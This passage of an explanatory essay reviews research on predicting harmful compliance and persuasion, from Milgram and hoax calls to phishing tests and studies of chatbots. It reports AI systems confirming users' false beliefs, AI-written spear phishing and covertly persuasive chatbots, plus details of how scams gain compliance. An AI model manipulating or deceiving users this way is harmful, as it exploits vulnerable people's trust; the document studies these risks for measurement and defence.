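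The two experiments do not show which difference between them changed the compliance rate. The nurses in the later experiment knew more about the drug and were not alone, but they also worked in different hospitals a decade later, when nurses may have been more willing to question doctors. The experiments do show that a rate measured in one setting can be nearly useless for predicting compliance in another that looks similar. A saver who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar investment, alone and late at night, is in much the same position as Hofling's nurses. If she knows the product or has somebody to ask, her position is closer to that of Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

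### Ordinary requests and poor forecasts

People can get a stranger to do something wrong without being an authority figure. Vanessa Bohns, Mahdi Roghanizad and Amy Xu (2014) had 25 students ask 108 strangers on a campus to write "pickle" in pen in a library book. About half of the strangers did it. Hardly anyone would do this unprompted, so the request accounts for practically the whole effect.

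Roseanna Sommers and Bohns (2019) made a more intrusive request. An experimenter asked arriving participants to unlock their phones and hand them over so that she could take them out of the room and check for some things. Of 103 people, 97% agreed. In a second experiment, telling people that they could refuse did not reliably change the compliance rate. Nobody searched the phones, but participants did not know that when they handed over their messages and photographs.

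In both studies, the researchers also asked people to predict the results, as Milgram and Hofling had. The table compares those predictions with what happened. It includes an experiment by Roghanizad and Bohns (2017), in which 45 people each asked ten strangers, either in person or by email, to fill in a questionnaire.

| Request | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give shocks up to 450 volts | 1.2%, from 14 Yale psychology students | 65% |
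| Give twice the maximum dose of a drug | 2 of 12 nurses and none of 21 student nurses said they would comply | 95% |
| Write in a library book | 28% | About 50% |
| Hand over an unlocked phone | 14% said a reasonable person would; 28% said they would | 97% |
| Fill in a questionnaire, asked in person | About 50% | About 70% |
| Fill in a questionnaire, asked by email | About 55% | About 2% |

Bohns attributes this to the awkwardness of refusing. Someone who refuses in person has to find the words and may seem to accuse the requester of bad intentions. People who only imagine the request think about whether it is reasonable and overlook that discomfort. This would also explain why people made the opposite mistake about email, where they can ignore a request without the awkwardness.

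Classic studies became famous partly because their results were surprising, so a list of them exaggerates how often forecasters go wrong. But Bohns and her colleagues have found in many experiments that people also underestimate compliance with ordinary requests. Experts seem to make the same mistake. The psychiatrists who read Milgram's plan expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts.

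A developer might ask a panel of experts or ordinary users whether people would follow a harmful instruction from a chatbot. Before relying on the answer, the developer should have the same panel predict the results of completed experiments, then check how far off the predictions were and in which direction. Those experiments should use text, because a panel that underestimates compliance with in-person requests may greatly overestimate compliance with written ones.

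### Hoax calls to restaurants

Between the early 1990s and 2004, a caller posing as a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and shops, accused an employee of theft and talked managers into strip-searching the employee. Police and reporters traced about 70 such calls in some 30 US states. In April 2004, an assistant manager at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, held an 18-year-old employee in an office for more than three hours on the caller's instructions. The assistant manager left her fiancé to guard the young woman, and he sexually assaulted her while the caller gave him orders. The abuse ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The fiancé went to prison, and a jury acquitted the man accused of making the calls.

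Here the harm was severe and nobody was taking part in a study. The caller was not physically present and relied on claiming authority and giving instructions one step at a time over the phone. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, but the managers stayed on the phone with their caller, who could answer doubts as they arose. The worker who refused came in late and had not agreed to any of the earlier steps.

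These cases don't show what share of managers complied, because nobody knows how many hung up. A caller who can keep dialling needs only a few people to obey, and the same is true of a chatbot that talks to millions.

### Which of these conditions an AI conversation shares

| Condition | Effect on harmful compliance | In a text conversation with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone directs each step | Strong increase in Milgram's experiments | Present if the chatbot tells the user what to do next, less so if it sets out options |
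| Refusing means a face-to-face clash | Increase | Absent; the user can close the window |
| The victim is out of sight | Increase | Usually present when the victim is someone else |
| Another person carries out the act | Increase | Present if the user passes the task to a colleague or a software agent |
| The subject is unfamiliar | Probable increase, from the nurse studies | Common, since people ask about things they don't know |
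| The request grows in small steps | Slight increase on average | Easy to arrange over a long conversation |
| Others refuse, or authorities disagree | Strong decrease | Absent unless the user asks someone else or checks another source |

The best reason to expect people to comply less with a chatbot than with Milgram's experimenter is that they can refuse it without a face-to-face confrontation. The 2% response to emails suggests that compliance could be far lower when the request is unsolicited. The difference is probably smaller once people have got to know the requester. After a week of messages, nearly half of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers did what the chatbot asked, though they thought it was human.

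Knowing that an authority is a machine may not make people much less likely to obey it. In 2023, Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's place in the version of Milgram's experiment that stops at 150 volts, and 90% of participants pressed every switch. But the robot was in the room with them, so we can't tell from this result whether people would obey the same instructions on a screen.

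## Check what happens to effects outside the study

The nurses in the two hospital experiments behaved very differently, although both orders were dangerous. Moving from an experiment to ordinary life also changes the setting, and researchers have measured how that alters effects by trying similar treatments in both. They can't do this with treatments that cause serious harm, so they use records of deaths and crimes to estimate how many a broadcast or news story caused.

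### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for instance through a reminder or a simpler letter, without removing options or changing prices much. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every suitable randomised trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", which design nudges for government agencies. They compared these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The control rates and sample sizes below come from an earlier version, *RCTs to Scale* (2020).

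| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average share who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical number of people in a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The nudge units' average effect, in percentage points, was 0.16 times the average effect in academic studies. This ratio is a transfer factor, which is the effect in the setting of concern divided by the effect in the study, on a stated scale.

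Most of the gap probably comes from selective publication rather than the setting. If a nudge adds two percentage points, a trial with 484 people per group will usually miss the effect, and will reach statistical significance mainly when chance exaggerates it. Academic researchers tend to publish the exaggerated results and not the others, whereas the units had recorded all their trials, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of nudge, since academics more often dealt with people in person while the units sent letters and emails.

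Removing 70% of the gap would lower the academic average to about 3.6 points and raise the transfer factor to about 0.4, a fairer first guess for the larger AI experiments, which leave less room for selective publication. For example, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with professional canvassers, recruited 6,923 people and was registered in advance. But 0.4 is still only a guess for chatbots, because it comes mostly from short messages about topics such as vaccinations, pension saving and unpaid fines.

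DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure, while people who worked on nudges professionally forecast 1.95 points. Someone who knows an effect mainly from journals is likely to overestimate it.

### Laboratories predict order better than size

Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) uses 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses in psychology to examine whether treatments that do better in the laboratory also do better outside it. The British Psychological Society puts the correlation between laboratory and field effects at about 0.7 overall but only 0.53 in social psychology, the branch that studies persuasion.

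The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?* reports that the field effect ran in the opposite direction from the lab effect in 30 of the 217 comparisons, about one in seven. Most of these reversals came from social psychology, perhaps partly because its laboratories report more small effects, which change sign more easily. Mitchell found that large effects held up better, which is mildly reassuring about the direction of the larger AI results.

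Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, used a stricter test. They started with about 80 papers and kept 12 pairs of studies that researchers had explicitly matched. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the treatments came in exactly the same order of strength in both settings. (An undated correction, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)*, lowered a related estimate but left this one alone.)

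They warn that researchers choose which comparisons to make and report. In an invented example with eight pairs of experiments, the correlation is 0.14, but it rises to 0.76 if two pairs go unreported. The correlation in the real data also depends on how much weight one newspaper study gets, and falls to 0.56 if all that study's outcomes count.

The rank correlation between laboratory and field effects can be high even when the field effects are much weaker. If every field effect were a sixth of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1. A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots is more persuasive can therefore put some trust in a laboratory comparison, provided that it measures the same kind of behaviour, but cannot use it to estimate the number of victims.

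One of the 12 pairs involved wrongdoing. Olivier Armantier and Amadou Boly (2013) hired people to mark exam papers, one of which came with money and a request to overlook mistakes. They ran the experiment with students in a Canadian laboratory and with temporary workers in Burkina Faso who thought the marking was an ordinary job. Higher pay and closer monitoring had broadly similar effects in both places. So laboratory results can sometimes predict what changes dishonest behaviour, at least when the dishonesty is petty and requires no lengthy persuasion.

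### Campaigns that change hardly any votes

Political campaigns are the best-studied case of persuasion outside the lab, and in American general elections they barely persuade anyone. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

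They think party loyalty explains much of this. Most voters already learn what they want to know from a candidate's party, and by the last weeks of a campaign they have heard plenty from both sides, so one more visit or leaflet adds little.

The exceptions fit that explanation. Campaigns did change votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who might be swayed by learning about it. They also had an effect when they contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded. Persuasion also worked better in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels offer less guidance.

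Investment fraud is more like the exceptions. A saver can't judge an unfamiliar fund by a party label, and she may never hear from anyone who opposes it. The fraudster looks for susceptible people, much as those campaigns did, and the effect has to last only until she transfers the money. Using the zero from general elections as the transfer factor for fraud would therefore be a mistake.

### Advertising that sold expensive loans

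Marianne Bertrand, Dean Karlan and colleagues (2010) found that the contents of a letter had a sizeable effect where people had real money at stake. A South African lender mailed loan offers to about 53,000 former customers, at interest rates from 3.25% to 11.75% a month. The researchers randomly varied both the rate and the contents of the letter, so they could express the effect of a photograph or a phrase as an equivalent change in the interest rate.

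Three features clearly raised demand: showing fewer examples of possible loans, not suggesting what to spend the money on, and including a photograph of an attractive woman. Each had about the same effect as cutting the interest rate by a quarter, for example from 8% a month to 6%. The researchers concluded that the letters appealed more to intuition than to reasoning.

This result suggests that crude cues can keep their power even when a decision matters personally, unlike in the Missouri exam experiment. A loan at 8% a month matters to the person who has to repay it, and a photograph gives them no information about whether to take it.

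However, few people were affected. Fewer than one in ten customers applied, so each feature probably changed the share who applied by well under one percentage point. It is also unclear whether borrowing hurt them. In another experiment, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman had a South African lender approve a random selection of applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. Those applicants were later more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, though they reported more stress.

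The researchers also found it hard to predict which features would matter. A company that relied on its staff's judgement to cut the most manipulative lines from a sales script might cut the wrong ones.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Over about 100 days in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, encouraged the killing. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence its broadcasts caused.

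Villages near a transmitter might differ from others in many ways besides reception, such as their distance from the capital, so he compared villages whose reception differed because of Rwanda's hills. Two villages may lie equally far from a transmitter, at a similar altitude and with similar access to roads, while a hill blocks the signal to only one of them. If the hill affected the killing only by blocking the radio, any remaining difference in violence is the effect of the broadcasts.

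Economists call this a natural experiment because something outside anyone's control determines who receives the treatment, much as a coin toss would. The method works only if hills affect the outcome solely by changing who receives the treatment. But hills might also slow a militia on foot, so Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for the local terrain and other features of each village.

He measured violence by the number of people prosecuted for it in each village. He estimated that the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total. It increased killing by both militias and civilians, and militia violence also rose in villages next to those with good reception.

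Scott Straus argued in 2007 that the station was not a main cause. Its reach was uneven, its most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the killing, and the perpetrators he interviewed mostly described being recruited face to face. These prisoners had a motive to blame the radio, and most did not, which gives his argument some support. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 to inferring the effect of propaganda from where people could receive it. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on who survived to make accusations and whom they accused.

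Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to, because an estimate that radio caused 10% of the violence leaves 90% to other causes. Comparing places where hills blocked the radio signal with places where they didn't gives better evidence of the effect's size than interviews do, since people often don't know what influenced them.

If the estimate is roughly right, people can be influenced to take part in even an extreme moral wrong. But an army, a government and organised militias backed the station. Some listeners may have learned from the broadcasts that killing Tutsi was now safe, or even expected, without changing their minds about whether it was right. A chatbot that urged violence in a country with working courts would have no such support, so the 10% estimate is weak evidence of how many people it could lead to violence.

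### Suicides after celebrity deaths

Suicide statistics provide evidence that news coverage can have lethal effects in peacetime. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of deaths by suicide after news coverage of the subject. Deaths by suicide rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's death by suicide. The typical study followed deaths for 28 days. They found no such rise after general reporting about suicide.

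These studies compare the number of deaths after the news with the number expected from earlier weeks or years, assuming that nothing else changed at the same time. A recession or a bad winter could break that assumption in a single study, but is unlikely to coincide with celebrity deaths in country after country. When reports mentioned the method the celebrity had used, deaths by that method rose by 30%. A general cause of distress would not explain the link to the reported method, so some of the effect is probably imitation. The journalists were not trying to persuade anyone, so harmful influence can occur without a manipulator.

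No experiment could have found this, because the extra deaths are too rare. At 14 suicides a year per 100,000 people, roughly the American rate, a 13% rise over four weeks is about one extra death per 700,000 people, or more than 450 across the country. By the usual formula, a randomised trial would need about 90 million people in each group to detect the rise reliably. A chatbot used by enough people could therefore cause hundreds of deaths without any feasible experiment detecting the effect.

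### A week of conversations with Claude

For AI, the closest equivalent to such records is chatbot logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Another rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher read a user's messages.

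The ratings covered three ways a conversation might lead people away from their own judgement. The AI might confirm false beliefs, such as a user's conviction that relatives were spying on him. Users might let it make moral judgements for them, or personal decisions, for instance by sending messages to a partner exactly as Claude had drafted them. The model also checked for signs that this had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. The rates for severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

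| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Moral judgements left to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions left to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The model looked for such signs in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, which is why the last figure in the bottom row can be the higher one. Some of these users had apparently lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble.

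Sharma and colleagues think the figures in the right-hand column are probably too low, because someone who comes to regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But they may also be too high, because the events are so rare that a few errors would change the figures a lot. If the model wrongly flagged signs of a regretted action in one conversation in 5,600, false alarms would account for the entire figure for actions. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four steps.

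The study also had no control group. Someone who sent an angry message that Claude had drafted might have written an equally angry one without it. We therefore can't use the logs to estimate the baseline rate, Claude's influence, or how many of the losses it caused. The researchers saw single conversations rather than each person's whole history with the chatbot, and they couldn't directly observe what users valued or did afterwards. They also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study provides almost no evidence about harm to other people.

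The study also doesn't show what a chatbot could do if someone told it to manipulate people, because users mostly asked for what they got and Claude went along. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. A company that relied on user ratings to find harm would miss the users who acted on false beliefs.

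The study also shows who is exposed. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation could have distorted their beliefs, and the more often it seemed to have done so. This is a correlation, and people in crisis may simply bring more distorted beliefs with them. But these users were already talking to the chatbot, so nobody had to seek them out.

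### The dispute over missing AI persuasion

In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued that the influence of AI systems isn't visible anywhere, though it ought to be if these systems can outdo professional canvassers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked at the November 2026 American midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertising. About 90% of that was spent by Republicans, who lost heavily. If the advertising had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

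*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, is more guarded. It ranks current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention. Experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world.

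The election results are weaker evidence than they look. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero suggests that adverts have little effect, whether or not AI generates them, and the experiments tested conversations rather than adverts. Polls also miss by several points for reasons unrelated to persuasion, and that error could easily hide a one-point effect in either direction.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that canvassed by text message are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Paid experiments skip the step of getting people to engage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says persuasiveness is the easy part compared with getting attention. He cites an estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching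 people, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving is not enough to transform an election.

Suppose the chatbot changed the vote of one in 20 people who replied. At a reply rate of 1.7%, it would change about one vote for every 1,200 people contacted. That overall effect would be too small to detect, even though the effect on people who talked to the chatbot would be as large as in many experiments. The lack of measured persuasion may therefore be due to how few people replied, which leaves open how persuasive the chatbot is once a conversation has begun.

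The distinction matters because persuaders have different needs. A campaign has to move a large number of people by a fixed date, against an opponent. A fraudster who sent a million messages and got the same reply rate would have 17,000 conversations, and could make a good living from a few dozen victims. A company whose assistant people already consult about their health or marriage doesn't need to win their attention. The midterms give a reason to lower estimates for unsolicited political messages, but hardly any reason to lower them for fraud or for assistants people already consult.

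Another reply to the sceptics is that successful covert influence leaves few traces. OpenAI could report only on the operations it caught, and those may have been the clumsy ones. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. AI can evidently improve such work, but it is still unknown whether the campaigns change public opinion. The difficulty of detecting influence is a reason for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the influence exists. The best direct test, Kalla's eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, found little effect.

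That result is an average, like the election results and the zero for campaign contact. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 300 more likely to do something disastrous, by 30 percentage points, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.1 percentage points, which among a million users would mean 1,000 more people doing something disastrous. An experiment as large as Kalla's, with 3,160 people, would have no realistic chance of detecting that effect.

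## Test real decisions with the harm removed

Even a large experiment would miss a harm that affects one user in several hundred, and no ethics board would let researchers cause it. But researchers can give people a decision that seems real and prevent any harm from it. For example, the caller who asks for personal details may work for the researchers, or participants may get back any money they lose. These designs depend on participants believing that the decision is real, because someone who guesses that nothing is at stake has no reason to be careful.

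### Mock scams

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a US government agency and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area in its name. They were nearly 86 years old on average and already belonged to a long-running study of ageing, so the researchers knew a good deal about their memory and finances. Over about seven weeks in late 2021, each person received letters and up to two phone calls about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file, and some also received emails. The caller asked them to confirm personal information.

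| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not answer or call back | 441 | 68.5% |
| Talked to the caller but were sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Talked without scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% |

A fraudster who calls strangers would care most about the 16.4%. But only 203 people talked to the caller, and 52% of them ended up in the last group. That 52% is a better guide to what happens once a conversation has begun, although people who answer calls from strangers may be more trusting than those who don't.

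The last group combines acts of very different seriousness, and it includes people who only confirmed that they had not changed their account. About 12% of the 644 gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nobody was asked for money, so the study covers only the first stage of a fraud.

Yu and colleagues think that real fraudsters would do better, because the caller put no pressure on anyone and the agency's name was unfamiliar. These are good reasons to expect more people to give away their details. But we can't infer from them how many would go on to transfer their savings, since a request for money is a clearer warning than a request for details.

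The results give reason to distrust surveys of fraud victims. In the last group, 6.7% of people said they had been defrauded before, compared with 12.6% of the sceptical people, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking about past fraud would therefore not have identified the people who were easiest to deceive. Screening for dementia would have missed most of them too, because 91 of the 106 did not have it.

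The university's review board approved the experiment. Because it relied on deception, the researchers did not ask for consent beyond what participants had given to the wider study. They planned to explain everything afterwards and add a talk on fraud, but the pandemic disrupted this. According to the paper, published in September 2023, the debriefing was still in progress almost two years after the calls. Participants who believed their benefits were in danger could have worried all that time. A board should insist on a letter or a call within days. It would probably also require a made-up agency, though this is less convincing than a real one, and forbid the researchers to keep sensitive details.

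### Phishing tests

In a phishing email, the sender poses as someone trustworthy to get people to click a link or give away a password. Many employers test their staff with harmless imitations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly four years of these tests at an American university, covering 19,341 employees and 17 campaigns. Staff clicked the link in 12.5% of the emails. In the campaigns that recorded whether they also entered their login details, they did so in only 3% of emails.

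Those rates come from partly different sets of emails, but counting every click as a victim would probably overstate the danger several times. People click out of curiosity or habit, and many stop when a page asks for something valuable.

Repeated tests may also teach people that clicking is safe. At the university, clicking only led to a page that explained the mistake. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking in one test raised the chance of clicking in the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The tendency was stronger among people who engaged with the explanation than among those who dismissed it, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that failing without harm had emboldened them. This is only suggestive, because people who engage with such pages may differ in other ways. If the interpretation is right, removing the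 harm changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure, and each person's first test is the most informative.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare AI with human writers. They sent one of four kinds of email to each of 101 people recruited mostly around universities. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for AI-written emails and 56% for AI-written emails that a person could correct. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Tailored emails did much better than ordinary ones, but the experiment was too small to show that AI and experts are equally good.

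The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they expected messages that matched their interests, and clicking on one was less careless than clicking on an unsolicited message. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity within a week, so the rates among people who read their emails were probably higher.

Some recent studies avoid the deception by asking people to judge messages instead. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 people, participants said they would click on 28.0% of AI-written text messages and 21.3% of human-written ones. The 6.7-point difference could be as low as −2.9 or as high as 16.3. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails as realistic and not very suspicious, especially when the emails seemed personal. These judgments are useful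 for comparing messages, but participants aren't making real decisions, and people who know they are judging emails look at them more closely than they would on a busy morning.

Employers can run real tests on employees without their consent because they treat the tests as training. Academic researchers need an ethics board's approval and usually a cover story. For *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, researchers at the University of Florida told participants that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others", and did not mention that they would receive simulated phishing emails. The participants had still agreed to take part in research, unlike most employees who are tested at work.

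Waiting longer to explain the deception gives better data but leaves people misled for longer. The company in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) sent its staff more than 13,000 test emails over a year and told people as soon as they clicked on one. This kept the deception short, but it also ended the test before anyone had to decide whether to enter a password.

### A harmless request after a week of conversation

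Phishing emails and cold calls leave little time to build trust. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with a chatbot and a person before either partner asked for anything. The ethics board accepted the deception as minimal risk, partly because people who meet online can never be sure who they are talking to. It also relied on several safeguards:

- The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress.
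- Conversations were platonic and text-only, with no links.
- Software flagged worrying messages, staff reviewed the chats twice a day, and there were rules for stopping.
- Volunteers learned the truth as soon as the week ended and could have their data deleted.

The researchers recorded no distress, but some volunteers had grown attached to the chatbot. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That attachment makes the design realistic, but it is also why the researchers stopped after seven days, although real scams last for months.

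The headline result, that 46% of participants installed an app for the chatbot and 18% for the human, is weaker than it looks. The chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons, so people may simply have preferred one of the apps. The sample was also small. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and of the remaining 22, ten installed the chatbot's app and four the human's. Because everyone was paired with both partners, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the chatbot's. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters.

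The study also had no group that received the request from a stranger, so it doesn't show what the week of conversation added. Volunteers may have installed the app because they assumed a university study would not introduce them to anyone dangerous. Gressel and colleagues caution that the 46% reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss".

A stronger version would randomly vary the final request. Some volunteers could get the app request, others a request for a small payment that the researchers would later refund, and others a request for a larger one. If far fewer volunteers agreed to pay than agreed to the app request, the 46% compliance rate would be weak evidence about fraud.

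### Stopping before the worst part

Another way to remove the harm is to let a dangerous sequence begin and stop it early. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated Milgram's procedure up to 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. He chose that point because of what Milgram's participants had done there:

1. In the version that Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants (82.5%) were willing to go past 150 volts.
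2. Of those 33, 26 (79%) continued to 450 volts.
3. In Burger's main condition, 70% were willing to go past 150 volts.
4. If 79% of them would also have continued to the end, about 55% of his participants would have obeyed fully.

The last step is the weak point because Burger never observed it. The 79% comes from 33 people in the early 1960s, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 89%. Even if the 70% were exact, that range would put full obedience between roughly 44% and 62%. The calculation also assumes that people in 2006 would have reacted to the later screams and silence as Milgram's participants did.

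Alan Elms, Milgram's former research assistant, argues in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that Burger's participants may not have been comparable to Milgram's. Burger turned away volunteers who had heard of Milgram's work or seemed likely to find the experience upsetting, and who might have been more likely to refuse. Burger also reduced the sample shock from 45 volts to 15, which may have made the machine seem less dangerous. Removing harm from the procedure may therefore have also made it easier to obey. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* raises a similar problem with a 2015 replication, in which obedience was higher than in Milgram's experiment but the shocks were weaker.

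Elms also cites Dominic Packer's analysis of eight versions of Milgram's experiment. Among participants who refused to continue, 150 volts was the most common stopping point, but 63% stopped at another level. An experiment that ends at 150 volts misses everyone who would have stopped later, along with most of the distress that made Milgram's results disturbing.

Miller's *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* was more favourable, because the method could revive research that had almost ceased. Both may be right, since the method suits some questions better than others. It can compare conditions, such as whether people obey a chatbot less than a person, without assuming anything about the later steps, and Elms accepts that use. Estimating how many people would go all the way requires the missing steps.

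Phishing tests show why it is risky to use one experiment's continuation rate to predict another's. In Milgram's version, about four in five people who passed the early point went on to the end. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, perhaps one in four people who clicked the link went on to enter their login details, judging by the rates for each step. A researcher who wants to stop a mock investment early should therefore wait until the participant has confirmed the transfer, rather than stopping when the account is opened, so that the participant makes the last decision without any money having to move.

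### Losses with a limit

Researchers can also let people lose something real if the loss is small or comes out of money the study supplied. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in games where an AI or a human tried to get secrets out of participants. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that the 16,000 participants had an incentive not to share information with an AI, so they had a reason to resist, unlike someone deciding whether to give to charity. The AI systems were still better than humans at extracting the information.

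Some experiments make participants believe they can lose money when they can't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people accept or reject an AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended partly on how well they did, but the researchers paid everyone the full $4. An ethics board will usually find this easy to approve, since the only surprise for participants is a pleasant one. But many online participants take part in dozens of studies, and if they learn that researchers always pay in full, they will stop believing in the losses.

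People may take more risks with money they have just received because it doesn't feel like their own. Economists call this the house-money effect, after gamblers who bet more freely with their winnings, and Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described it in 1990. A participant who loses a $20 bonus is no poorer than when she arrived, but a saver who loses $20,000 may have to change her retirement plans. Experiments with bonuses may therefore overstate how readily people would risk their savings. Researchers can reduce the problem by making participants earn the money, or by paying them some weeks before the decision so that they come to count on it, but losing it would still matter less than losing retirement savings.

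The best feature of this design is that researchers can vary the sum and measure how the chatbot's influence changes as the stakes rise, which a study with one stake level can't show. Researchers would randomly assign both the sum and the chatbot, so that every stake level has its own control group. Without those groups, they couldn't tell whether larger sums had weakened the chatbot's influence or had just made everyone more cautious.

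Imagine that a chatbot promotes a bad investment to people who have $1, $10 or $100, with these results:

| Stake | Odds ratio for investing |
|---|---|
| $1 | 3.0 |
| $10 | 2.4 |
| $100 | 1.9 |

Each tenfold increase in stakes multiplies the odds ratio by about 0.8. If the pattern continued, the odds ratio at $100,000 would be about 1, meaning the chatbot would have no influence. The slope is good evidence up to $100, the most anyone in the experiment had at stake, but extending it by three more tenfold steps is guesswork. In the Indian ultimatum games, the sharpest change came only when a year's income was at stake.

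Estimating slopes also takes large samples. Showing that an effect halves between two stake levels takes about 16 times as many participants as detecting it at the lower stakes. This is one reason the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with bonuses from £0.50 to £4, leaves the slope so uncertain. To afford larger sums, researchers can work where incomes are low, as in Nairobi, or pay only a random few participants in full. The second option is cheaper, but people may treat a one-in-fifty chance of losing $1,000 more like a loss of $20.

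### Following real advice

People who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage already have something to lose, so researchers can study real stakes without creating any, as long as they keep the chatbot from giving bad advice. Luettgau and colleagues had a second AI model check every reply and block anything that looked harmful. Blocking was rarely necessary, since people who later reviewed the replies found only 0.09% potentially harmful. Participants knew that the adviser was an AI, received a warning to treat its advice with caution, and learned where to find mental health support. Because the study hid nothing important from them, it avoided the usual conflict between deception and risk.

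Of the people who discussed a personal problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75.6% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that talked about hobbies. Among those who discussed a problem, giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

GPT-4o, which gave the advice, also scored how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. People seemed slightly less likely to follow advice with a high combined score, but the 95% interval just includes zero (estimate −0.08, interval −0.17 to 0.01). The study therefore found no clear evidence that people adjusted their reliance to the stakes. The researchers conclude that users did not adjust, but the data are also compatible with a modest decline.

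Compliance was more clearly related to the seriousness of the problem. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems and least likely when they rated their problem as very serious, though 62% still did so. People with very serious problems may be more cautious, or may find it harder to act.

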